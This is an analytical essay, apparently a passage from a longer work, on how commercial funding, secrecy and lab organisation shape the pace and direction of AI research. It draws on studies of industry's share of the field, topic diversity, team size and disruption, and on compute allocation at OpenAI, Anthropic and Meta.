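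The two came closer to agreeing once they put numbers on the claim. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make $10 billion 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size. He estimated that, all things considered, not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. He thought this money would go more directly towards advanced AI than most investment, and that there was some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race.

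Another commenter thought the total was far too high because even the largest companies could not have hired people and bought equipment fast enough to spend that much. He suggested about $50 billion for the major companies combined. If that is right, $10 billion would be a 20 per cent increase, and Christiano would presumably have to raise his estimate of the delay.

They also disagreed about how to share out credit. Christiano objected that if GPT-3, the Transformer, OpenAI's founding and everything else that had mattered each had an effect as large as the one Habryka proposed, the total would far exceed the variation in AI investment to be explained. He later noticed a flaw in this argument. When many independent causes each push investment up or down, the typical variation they produce together is the square root of the sum of their squares. A hundred causes that each move investment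 by $10 billion therefore produce a typical variation of only $100 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². So ChatGPT could have had a large effect even if many other things did too.

The bigger uncertainty is how long the effect lasted. If ChatGPT only brought forward investment that GPT-4 would have attracted a few months later, its effect on progress was modest. If it made Google and Microsoft compete harder for years, the effect could be much larger than estimates based only on the first year's funding.

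### Progress since 2024

AI progress sped up in the years after ChatGPT. METR measures the length of tasks that the best models can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs to do them. Tadepalli reports that this length doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. METR put the doubling time at 89 days from 2024 onwards, though a later correction lowered the results for recent models by up to a fifth.

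Money is one possible cause, but at around the same time laboratories also adopted reasoning training, which helps with the long software tasks METR uses, and started using AI in their own research. Tadepalli uses an estimate that 46 per cent of the growth in task length came from better algorithms and the rest from more compute. This split does not separate the effect of ideas from the effect of money, because investors paid for the chips and also for the researchers and experiments that produced the algorithms.

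Azoulay and colleagues compared fields that had lost a star researcher with similar fields that had not. AI funding allows no such comparison, because the investment boom reached all the leading laboratories at about the same time. The effects Christiano and Habryka had in mind would also be hard to see in the trend. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 131 days, bringing progress forward by four weeks would make those tasks about 16 per cent longer at any given date, and sixteen weeks would make them about 80 per cent longer. METR's margin of error for a single model is often wider than these differences.

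## How commercial incentives change what is studied and published

Commercial funding affects what researchers study and who learns the results, as well as how fast the field moves. A company wants its research to help it more than it helps its rivals. This is hard to achieve because anyone who understands an idea can use it.

### Research that rivals can use

In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson argued that companies spend too little on basic research because much of its value goes to people who did not pay for it, in what economists call spillovers. Suppose a better training method would cost $20 million to find and would save each of five laboratories $15 million. The five together would save $75 million, but a laboratory that found the method and published it would lose $5 million. A laboratory therefore won't look for the method unless it can keep it to itself or charge the others for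 it.

Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 why it is hard to charge for an idea. Buyers can't tell what the idea is worth until they hear it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Arrow expected companies to neglect basic research most of all, since its results are hard to predict and mainly useful for doing more research.

Nelson thought companies with many different products would fund more basic research than others, because they are more likely to have a use for whatever they discover. Google, for example, paid for the work on the Transformer, and by 2019 it was using a model based on it to interpret search queries. But OpenAI used the same published design for its GPT models, and eventually for ChatGPT, which competes with Google's search engine.

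In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), Arora, Belenzon and Sheer took about 800,000 papers that companies published between 1980 and 2015 and checked whose patents cited them. Companies did more research when their own inventions drew on it, and less when their rivals' inventions did.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) gives several reasons why technology companies published so much AI research. A published method is worth most to a company that already has the data and computers to use it. Researchers like to publish, so a company that lets them finds it easier to hire. And for years the largest technology companies sold different things. Google sold search advertising and Facebook ran a social network, so neither lost much when the other learned to build a better language model.

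The last reason has weakened since ChatGPT was released. The leading laboratories now sell much the same product to the same customers, and a method one of them publishes can lose it business within months. The findings of Arora and colleagues imply that laboratories in this position will share less, or do less research that others can use.

### Industry's share of AI research

Companies dominate the expensive parts of the field. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) compares companies with universities on staff, data, compute and the models they produced. A summary on the website of UAEH, a Mexican university, gives several of the paper's figures with dates. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index figures on new doctorates.

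| Measure | Earlier | Later | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI doctorates who took jobs in industry | 41% in 2011 | 71% in 2022 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% in 2000 | 38% in 2020 | UAEH |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% in 2010 | 96% in 2021 | UAEH |
| Leading benchmark results that involved industry | 62% in 2017 | 91% in 2020 | UAEH |

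According to the 2025 AI Index, companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023. Universities are the main source of highly cited papers, according to the same report.

Companies account for a much larger share of the largest models than of papers. Even in 2020, most papers at the leading conferences had no company co-author. Model size is measured by the number of parameters, so a company can produce the largest models by buying chips, without having a new idea. These figures are good evidence that companies control large-scale implementation, but weaker evidence about who has the ideas.

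Money explains most of the gap in scale between companies and universities. In 2021, US government agencies other than the Department of Defense gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research, according to Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. Google spent the same amount on DeepMind alone in 2019. The number of university research staff in AI had stayed about level since 2006, while companies' hiring had risen eightfold.

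Neil Thompson, one of the three researchers behind these figures, contrasts AI with pharmaceuticals. A university can find a promising drug target at reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to a company. He thinks AI research is harder to divide this way, because a new function for a model such as ChatGPT has to be built on top of the whole model, which a company owns.

Established academics have moved to companies too. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin studied professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. After a departure, students from that university founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them, probably because they had learned less about AI. So when a company hires a professor, the field may lose several researchers whom the professor would have taught. But the study measured start-ups rather than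 research, and students who would have founded one may have done research elsewhere.

Researchers who stay at universities increasingly work on the same things as companies. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods, tools and datasets in university and company papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022, and found that the two groups grew more alike, particularly after a major change in technology. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) studied about 9,250 papers published with code and found that purely academic and purely industrial teams still behaved quite differently. Mixed teams worked more like companies, and their papers and code did better than those of other teams.

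### Fewer topics

A firm's best choice of problem may be a bad one for the field. Suppose three laboratories can each work on one of two problems, and one laboratory would be enough to solve either. The first problem is worth $100 million to whoever solves it first, and the second is worth $30 million. If all three race for the first, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth about $33 million on average. None gains by switching, so the second problem goes unsolved and two laboratories duplicate the work of the third. Hopenhayn and Squintani analysed races of this kind in 2016 and found that competitors crowd into the areas that seem to pay best.

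Klinger and colleagues looked for signs of this in AI. They collected 1.84 million papers that researchers had posted online before peer review, up to August 2020, and picked out those about AI. A program grouped the words in the papers' summaries into topics, of which 557 were specific enough to use. The team then measured diversity in several ways. One measure is

diversity = sum of *p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ × *d*ᵢⱼ over all pairs of topics

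where *p* is a topic's share of the research and *d* is how rarely two topics appear in the same papers. If half of a field's papers are about recognising photographs and half about recognising video, *d* is small and so is the field's diversity. If half are about photographs and half about formal logic, the shares are the same but the diversity is much higher.

On this measure and a simpler one, diversity rose quickly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017, although the number of papers kept growing rapidly. To compare companies with everyone else, the team drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015. Samples of papers with a company author were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, advertising, recommendation systems and using graphics chips more efficiently. Universities gave relatively more attention to medical scans, healthcare,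 law and ethics.

The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. The team compared 188 of them from 2018 to 2020, adjusting for how much each had published. Companies usually studied a narrower range of topics, but by the paper's test statistics, the difference was clearly larger than chance in only five of 18 versions of the comparison. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. These universities work closely with companies, which may have influenced them. But academics also compete for citations and prizes, which could lead them to the same topics even without commercial funding.

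Levelling off is also milder than the paper's title suggests, and a field can reasonably concentrate on a method that works, but it risks neglecting alternatives. Neural networks were neglected for long periods, and became practical partly because companies had developed fast graphics chips for video games. A neglected method can take decades to become useful, and few companies will wait that long. Klinger and colleagues quote the researcher Joshua Tenenbaum, who takes comfort from the history of backpropagation, which for decades was interesting mathematics that accomplished little. He hopes his own group's work may become useful in the same way.

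### Novel papers and cited papers

Companies may also do a different kind of research on the topics they choose. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) examined AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020, sorted by whether their authors worked at universities, companies or both. Papers from 2015 by company-only teams were 74 per cent more likely than those by university-only teams to reach the most-cited tenth within five years. The study also used a list of 173 well-known models. Of those from 2022, companies produced 25 and universities two. Every model on the list had at least 1,000 citations, which favours laboratories that get plenty of attention.

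Academic teams did better on novelty. In the study, a paper counts as novel if it cites kinds of work that other papers rarely cite together. In 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high on this measure as the median company paper. One highly novel paper used Bayesian statistics to help a neural network interpret chest X-rays.

Novelty of this kind is quite different from a fundamental advance. The study's example of a highly cited paper introduced Adam, one of the field's most common optimisers. Later systems build on Adam far more than on most papers that combine two distant subjects. The Transformer paper mostly cites other work on neural networks and language, so it would probably score low on novelty too.

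After accounting for factors such as team size, seniority, year and subfield, Liang and colleagues found that company teams still received about 20 per cent more citations than academic ones, assuming the study used natural logarithms. The gap in novelty also remained, but it was less than half the gap between robotics, the most novel subfield, and language processing, the least novel, so subfield matters more for novelty than the type of employer does.

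Teams that mixed company and university researchers did not combine the advantages of both. Their papers tended to get many citations but score low on novelty when the first and last authors, who usually lead the work, came from companies, and to score high on novelty but get few citations when both came from universities.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) looks at who paid for the research instead of who employed the authors. It covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences and identifies funders from each paper's acknowledgements. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. The table covers papers from 2018 to 2022.

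| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Average age of the work they cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 4.92 years |
| None declared | 19,820 | 10 | 5.03 years |

The study's headline percentages are misleading. It reports that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had a high impact, against 4 per cent of those with public or non-profit funding and 2 per cent of the rest, but these figures are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 10 if ten of its papers have at least ten citations each. Ten papers with ten citations each score 100 per cent, but a hundred such papers still have an h-index of 10 and score 10 per cent. The method penalises large groups, and publicly funded papers are by far the largest. Company-funded papers are still well ahead when compared by median, which is fairer.

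The differences behind the other two findings are small. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than other papers cited them, but the same bias was stronger among publicly funded papers and among unfunded papers. Company-funded papers also cited newer work than publicly funded papers did, but by less than two months on average.

All three studies report correlations, which can't show whether companies make research narrower and more popular or simply hire and fund people who already do popular research on a few topics. Some evidence supports the second explanation. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2021) followed the careers of AI researchers and found that those with more citations were more likely to move to industry. Their citations rose further after the move, but the gain faded the longer they stayed. Gnewuch and Ruas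 report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so funding explains less than 2 per cent, not the 13.3 per cent they state.

### What laboratories no longer publish

Gnewuch and Ruas think company-funded conference papers declined after 2020 because companies were moving to their own websites and to technical reports, where they can publish without peer review. The decline therefore does not necessarily mean that companies were doing less research. In these reports, companies can also leave out whatever they want to keep secret. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, released in March 2023, was about 100 pages long but omitted the model's size, architecture, training method and any description of the data. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

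Google was slower to restrict publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and had made it harder to get approval to publish others. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release findings that rivals could use or that made its Gemini models look bad. One said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper today.

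Companies sometimes have reason to suppress criticism as well as methods. A company that sells language models, for example, has little to gain from paying people to publish the models' faults. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two leaders of Google's AI ethics team, helped write a paper on the risks of large language models, and Google opposed its publication. Klinger and colleagues say the dispute led Google to dismiss both of them. Google said that Gebru had resigned and that it had dismissed Mitchell for breaking its code of conduct.

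Secrecy can slow the field while helping one company. Suppose one laboratory finds a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 2, and four others each find a different method with a gain of 1.5. If everyone publishes, all five can combine the methods for a total gain of about 10. If nobody does, the first laboratory has a gain of 2 and the others have 1.5. The field loses most of its progress, but the first laboratory has a lead it would not have had if everyone had published. No laboratory can fix this by publishing alone, since it would give away its own improvement and get nothing back.

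Real losses are smaller than this because improvements overlap, as the ablation experiments on Transformers showed, and researchers who change jobs take many of the secrets with them. But some results do a lot of good only because somebody published them. If DeepMind had kept its Chinchilla result secret in 2022, its rivals might have continued to waste compute until one of them ran the same expensive measurements.

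Secrecy can also encourage research by making it more profitable. A laboratory would not spend $20 million to find a method worth $15 million to it, but it might if keeping the method secret for a year brought in another $10 million from customers. When the secret gets out, everyone gains from a method that nobody would otherwise have looked for. Whether secrecy slows the field overall depends on how much extra research it leads laboratories to fund, which nobody has measured for AI.

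### "More companies than ideas"

Some researchers think commercial funding has done more harm than good. In a June 2024 interview with Patel, *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, François Chollet said OpenAI had probably set back progress towards artificial general intelligence by five to ten years. Chollet, who created the programming library Keras and was then at Google, said OpenAI had caused frontier laboratories to stop publishing, and that excitement about its language models had drawn people and money away from other AI research. He thought progress had been faster around 2015, when far fewer people worked on AI but they explored more directions.

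Chollet supported his view of language models with ARC-AGI, a test he designed in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few small coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is meant to need a new rule, so memorised answers should not help. Chollet said ordinary people scored about 85 per cent, while the best program at the time scored about 35 per cent. He doubted that a language model would reach 80 per cent within a year, though he did not rule it out. In a talk that August, he attributed the models' apparent progress to superficial, brittle fixes, according to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*.

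In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that followed o1, scored 76 per cent on an early version of the ARC-AGI test, and 88 per cent with about 170 times as much computation. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had verified scores of about 98 per cent for models from Google and Anthropic. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, gives the solver small games without explaining the rules or the goal. People can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5 per cent when the foundation launched the test in March 2026. Six months later, in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

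Chollet was partly right about the technology. He had said in the interview that ordinary language models failed because they did not adapt to a new problem while working on it, and that the solution would combine neural networks with some kind of search. Models like o3 do spend a long time trying approaches before they answer, and Chollet called o3's result a breakthrough. But he had also called language models an "off-ramp" from the path to general intelligence, and o3 came from a company that had put most of its money into them.

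Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without OpenAI, so the figure of five to ten years is untestable, but the reasons behind it can be checked a little. In Klinger and colleagues' data, topics stopped becoming more diverse around 2017, three years before GPT-3 and more than five before ChatGPT, so OpenAI can hardly have started the trend alone. Each researcher now contributes less than in 2015, which is unsurprising because the same has happened in chips, where nobody blames one company's product.

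Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related complaint to Patel in November 2025. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that scaling, meaning training similar models with more data and compute, had "sucked out all the air in the room", leaving "more companies than ideas". He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and the next five years an age of scaling, and thought research was about to matter more again. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference, but not to transform everything.

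Sutskever argued that new ideas need less compute than people think. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64, which he estimated were equivalent to about two of today's chips. Patel objected that the Transformer became famous only after people had tested it with more and more compute. A laboratory with fifty ideas still has to find out which one is the next Transformer. Sutskever has an interest in being right, because his start-up has much less money than the largest laboratories.

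Sutskever's claim about ideas fits some of the evidence. It would help explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot arrived at much the same way of training reasoning models. Anthropic's surplus of ideas doesn't contradict him if most of those ideas are small. Progress did not stall after he spoke, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped, but the laboratories have not published enough to tell whether a new idea or more scale was responsible. Sutskever also withholds some of his ideas. When asked why people learn from so much less data than models do, he replied that he had opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". His prediction about a hundredfold increase in training compute can't be tested for about three years, if compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year.

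### The case for scaling

A company may be right to scale up what it has. Sutskever himself says companies love scaling because it is a low-risk investment, since more data and compute reliably give a better model. Scaling can also help new ideas produce results, as it did with the Transformer and Chinchilla. When DeepSeek applied its method for training reasoning models to a much smaller model, that model improved less. On this view, the money spent on bigger language models helped produce the reasoning models that solved Chollet's puzzles.

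An invented example shows when scaling is the better choice. Suppose a laboratory has $1 billion. It can double its compute or fund 100 research projects at $10 million each, and each project has a small chance of making models ten times as efficient. A tenfold gain is equivalent to 3.3 doublings of compute. If each project has a 1 per cent chance of success, the laboratory can expect one success on average, so research yields more than three times as many doublings on average as buying chips. But there is a 37 per cent chance that all 100 projects fail. If each project's chance of success is below 0.3 per cent, chips are better even on average.

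Because rivals can use a laboratory's ideas but not its chips, research has to succeed more often to be worth funding. Suppose the chips give the laboratory an advantage for three years, while rivals copy a new idea after one. Research then has to produce three times as many doublings to be worth as much to the laboratory, which requires a success rate of about 0.9 per cent. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent, funding research would advance the field faster, but the laboratory does better by buying chips.

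## How laboratories organise around a few researchers

A laboratory that funds new ideas still has to decide who chooses them. If few people have good ideas, it also has to decide how much compute and how many colleagues to give each of them, and how to keep product work from taking up their time.

Suppose a laboratory can fund five exploratory projects this year, chosen either by its chief scientist alone or by five researchers who pick one each. Each of the chief scientist's projects has a 20 per cent chance of success, and each of the others' has a 12 per cent chance. If the chief scientist's projects all rest on the same hunch, they succeed or fail together, so the chance of at least one success is still 20 per cent. If the five researchers' projects are independent, that chance is 47 per cent. Central control does better when a project needs the whole budget to work at all, because five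 researchers with a fifth of the compute each would then find nothing.

### Who gets the compute

OpenAI researchers apply to senior executives for computing "credits", according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026), a Financial Times investigation that drew on ten current and former employees. People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models often got no credits, or too few to show whether an idea worked. Too few credits can be worse than none, because a weak test may lead everyone to believe that a good idea has failed.

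The best-documented dispute involved Jerry Tworek, the vice-president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models. He wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to Tworek said that the company's leaders refused him more compute and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Tworek left in January 2026. NDTV Profit's *Hard To Do At OpenAI* (2026) reproduces his farewell note, in which he said he wanted to explore research that is hard to do at the company.

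Commercial pressure may have displaced research here, or it may have been an ordinary scientific disagreement. People familiar with the dispute told the Financial Times that Pachocki doubted Tworek's approach and thought the existing design of language models more promising. He may have been right. A laboratory short of compute has to refuse most requests for it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a refusal was scientific or commercial.

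Tworek's note also lists "discovering chinchilla scaling before it was called chinchilla" among his work at OpenAI. If that is accurate, DeepMind's correction of the Kaplan rule was another simultaneous discovery, and OpenAI had not disclosed its version.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the newspaper's account. He said long-term, foundational research still takes up most of the company's compute and investment, including hundreds of projects that staff had started themselves. Only part of this claim can be checked against the available accounts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on running models for customers. The estimate is based on documents shown to investors that September, so it includes projections for the last few months of the year. TechSpot reports that all research and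 development spending, including pay, rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, while the cost of serving customers rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion. Research and development therefore fell from 75 to 72 per cent of the two combined.

So there was no large shift of money from research to serving customers. But the employees were complaining about a shift within research and development, from work such as studying continual learning to building the next version of ChatGPT's model. Chen and his critics might agree about which projects got the chips but disagree about which of them count as long-term.

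Anthropic's figures are more recent and come from its prospectus. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) calculates how the company's compute is split, giving upper limits for free access to Claude and lower limits for research.

| Compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
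| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold between these two periods, and the share of its compute that went to research and internal use rose too. The company says customers wanted more compute than it had, so it could presumably have sold some of what it kept. This is fairly strong evidence against the simple view that commercial success takes compute away from research. The figures don't show who inside the company got the compute, and "internal use" includes running Claude for Anthropic's own staff.

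A team's share of the compute budget is also a poor guide to what it can do, because the total is growing. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. A team whose share fell by half would still have 1.5 times its previous budget, though a test at frontier size would probably also cost more.

Product pressure can change what researchers work on even when it doesn't take away their chips. Ilya Sutskever told Patel that, from what he hears, every company has teams that write new tasks for training models to reason, and that people take inspiration from the public tests they want a model to do well on at release. This work counts as research under any accounting definition, even though the teams choose it to suit the launch.

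### Who left OpenAI, and why

The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 counts at least 11 executives and project leaders who left OpenAI between April and mid-July 2026 (*OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路*, 2026). It links the departures to a shift in strategy towards business customers, in which OpenAI demoted or closed exploratory work on video, hardware and science.

Bill Peebles, who led the video model Sora, fits this explanation. He left after OpenAI ended Sora as a separate product. Sora had reportedly used about $1 million of computing a day. Quartz (2026) reports that when Peebles left, he argued that such research needs to be insulated from a company's main product priorities. But Sora was itself a consumer product, so OpenAI was choosing between products as well as between products and research.

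Several other departures had different causes. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran the products, moved to a part-time advisory role because of her health, and that the marketing chief left to recover from cancer. Joshua Achiam, who had worked on safety, said he could pursue that mission from outside a frontier laboratory. In August, two of the company's most senior commercial executives also announced they were leaving, and too much attention to commerce is unlikely to explain their decisions. Of the researchers who left in 2026, only Tworek and Peebles clearly gave research priorities as a reason in their own words. The Financial Times adds Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave and joined Anthropic, but she did not comment.

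### Small teams and disruptive papers

The usual argument for giving researchers a small team comes from *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* by Wu, Wang and Evans (2017). They analysed about 42 million journal articles from 1954 to 2014, as well as American patents and GitHub software projects. *Nature* published a later version in 2019 that covered 65 million works, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019).

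Wu and colleagues wanted to separate work that starts something new from work that builds on what exists. They used a measure called the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith had introduced for patents:

*D* = (*N*_F − *N*_B) / (*N*_F + *N*_B + *N*_R)

For a given paper, *N*_F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *N*_B is the number that cite it and at least one of its references, and *N*_R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. A score of 1 means that every later paper citing it cites none of its references, and a score of −1 means that every one also cites at least one of them.

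Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 50 per cent for software and 30 per cent for patents as teams grew from one member to fifty. A solo author was as likely as a team of five to write one of the most-cited 5 per cent of papers, but 72 per cent more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5 per cent. Part of the difference comes from the kinds of research that small and large teams do, but nearly two-thirds of it remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes and controlled for topic.

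Their results also suggest that a funder can't get disruptive work just by paying small teams. Small teams that acknowledged money from major government agencies were as likely as large ones to develop existing ideas. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, or teams may feel bound to do what they promised.

Other researchers have pointed out for years that a paper's score on the index can fall just because it lists more references. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the paper in question, 20 cite it with one of its references, and 20 cite only its references. The score is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. Suppose the paper had listed ten more references. If 20 of the 60 also cite one of these, and another 100 papers cite only the references, the score drops to (40 − 40)/200, or zero, although the paper's contribution is the same.

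Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that small teams get higher disruption scores because they cite fewer references. They analysed 47 million publications and found that the average score falls steeply as the number of references rises to about 30, then stays near zero. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, larger teams scored higher. They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. The new index was better at identifying Nobel Prize-winning papers and other recognised breakthroughs, and large teams scored higher on it too.

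Lin, Yang and Wu replied within weeks in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). Their example is a 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a new state of matter, in sodium just after another group had made one in rubidium. The sodium paper won a share of a Nobel Prize, but it plainly built on the rubidium result. It scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one.

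The new index gives famous papers high scores because most of their references are obscure. A paper can score below zero against a reference only if that reference has more than half as many citations as the paper itself. A famous paper therefore scores high against nearly all its references, and its average is high whether or not it displaced its most important predecessor. Of 107 Nobel papers that the old index classed as building on earlier work, the new one classed 106 as disruptive.

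This is a good argument against the new index, but it supports only part of the original claim. Lin and colleagues compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that teams were more likely than solo authors to write papers in the 5 per cent that build most strongly on earlier work. They did not report the same test for the most disruptive 5 per cent. They also found no consistent link between the old index and the number of references. This contradicts Huang and Xie, perhaps because the samples differed. It seems reasonably well established that large teams often develop existing ideas, but it is again unclear whether small teams are better at disruption.

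Research on team size is a weak guide for an AI laboratory. Wu and colleagues found that computer science and engineering were the consistent exceptions to the original pattern, and attributed this to having data on journals but not conferences. A small team in these studies also has only about three people, so the Transformer paper, with eight authors, came from a fairly large team, and Meta's core group of about 50 would be a very large one.

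### Whether visionaries add up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that putting the people with the best ideas in the same building often fails to speed up research. He was writing about AI safety, and giving his impression of the field rather than data. He thought that researchers with their own vision each tend to pursue a different path. Assistants and good support speed them up a little, but a second visionary mostly starts a second path, so finding more visionaries does little to shorten the time that any one path takes.

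One objection is that more paths raise the chance that one is very good. If the value of a path follows a Pareto distribution and nobody can tell in advance which is best, the expected value of the best of *n* paths grows as *n*^(1/α). Doubling the number of visionaries raises it by 41 per cent if α = 2 and by 82 per cent if α = 1.16. A heavier tail makes extra people more valuable here, whereas it made them less valuable in the line of researchers described earlier, because there the field could see who was best and had already hired them.

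Soares's argument still holds despite this objection if every path takes a long time. If the right idea takes one person ten years of thought, a hundred people on a hundred paths will probably find a better idea, but they will still need ten years.

Other critics thought the problem was the state of the field. When nobody knows which approach works, it makes sense for people to try different ones, and they can work together once one approach does better than the rest. Some also blamed the culture of safety research, which in their view rewards people for inventing their own framework. Academic journals, by contrast, push researchers to build on existing work, since a slightly more elegant version of a known result is hard to publish.

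Researchers who make models more capable have an advantage here, because they share a measure of success. If two researchers each reduce a model's error, a colleague can usually combine their changes and test the result, even if the gains overlap. "Attention Is All You Need" combined other groups' methods in this way. Soares's argument fits better where researchers disagree about what to build. Tworek and Pachocki had both worked on reasoning models, but having both did not help OpenAI explore continual learning once they disagreed about how to do it.

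### A small group inside Meta

Meta has made the largest attempt to gather elite researchers inside an existing company. In June 2025 Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, whom he had recruited as part of a $14.3 billion investment in Wang's data company, Scale AI. Shengjia Zhao, one of the researchers hired from OpenAI, became chief scientist in July.

In August Meta divided the organisation into four parts. A small core group called TBD Lab would train the largest models. The other three were a product group, an infrastructure group and FAIR, Meta's older research laboratory. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from those three and spared TBD Lab. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Roughly 3,000 people remained, about 2 per cent of them in TBD Lab.

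Organising a laboratory around a few researchers shields them from product work by giving that work to other people in the same company. It also ranks colleagues publicly. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's FAIR laboratory and doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence, left Meta around the end of 2025 to start his own company.

The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about nine months after Meta set up the laboratory. It performed close behind the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in independent tests, and was a large improvement on Llama 4, which Meta had released a year earlier. Meta said its new methods could match the performance of the larger Llama 4 model then available, with less than a tenth of the compute.

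If that claim is right, the new group did impressive work in a year, but its gain roughly equals Epoch AI's best guess for a year of progress across the field. Llama 4 had also been disappointing, so some of the gain probably came from adopting what rivals already knew. Meta's experience is therefore decent evidence that money and a few dozen well-chosen people can bring a rich company back near the frontier within a year, but not yet that such a group can advance the frontier.

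### Companies built for a few researchers

Investors have also put large sums into companies that consist of little except researchers. The table gives figures from press reports at the time.

| Company | Founded | Money raised | Staff | Released by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | $3 billion by April 2025 | About 20 in early 2025 | Nothing |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Early 2025 | $2 billion in July 2025 | About 30 at launch | Tinker, a service for fine-tuning existing models |
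| Periodic Labs | 2025 | $300 million in September 2025 | More than 20 | Nothing |
| Humans& | 2025 | $480 million in January 2026 | About 20 | Nothing |

Safe Superintelligence is the purest example of a laboratory organised around a few researchers. Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to build a safe superintelligence before selling any product. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had raised about $150 million for each employee. Gross left for Meta that summer, after Meta reportedly tried to buy the company.

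Sutskever has argued that his company, Safe Superintelligence, is less outmatched than its fundraising suggests, because larger rivals spend much of their money on serving customers and on staff who build and sell products. Anthropic's accounts fit this argument poorly, because at least $5.93 billion of its compute spending in six months went to research, training and internal use. That is about twice the total Safe Superintelligence had raised by April 2025.

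If Safe Superintelligence spent its $3 billion over five years and still had 20 staff, it would have $30 million a year per person. Anthropic spends a little over $2 million a year on research compute per employee, though many of its roughly 5,300 employees do no research. A researcher at Safe Superintelligence might therefore get to test far more of her own ideas, as long as they don't need a frontier-sized model.

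It is too early to judge these companies by their results. Two years is a short time to find a fundamental advance, and a company that publishes nothing may have found one. It is also hard for investors to tell whether a company without a product is taking its time or failing. One predictable weakness is that a company of 20 people loses much of what investors paid for when a founder leaves, as has happened repeatedly at Thinking Machines.

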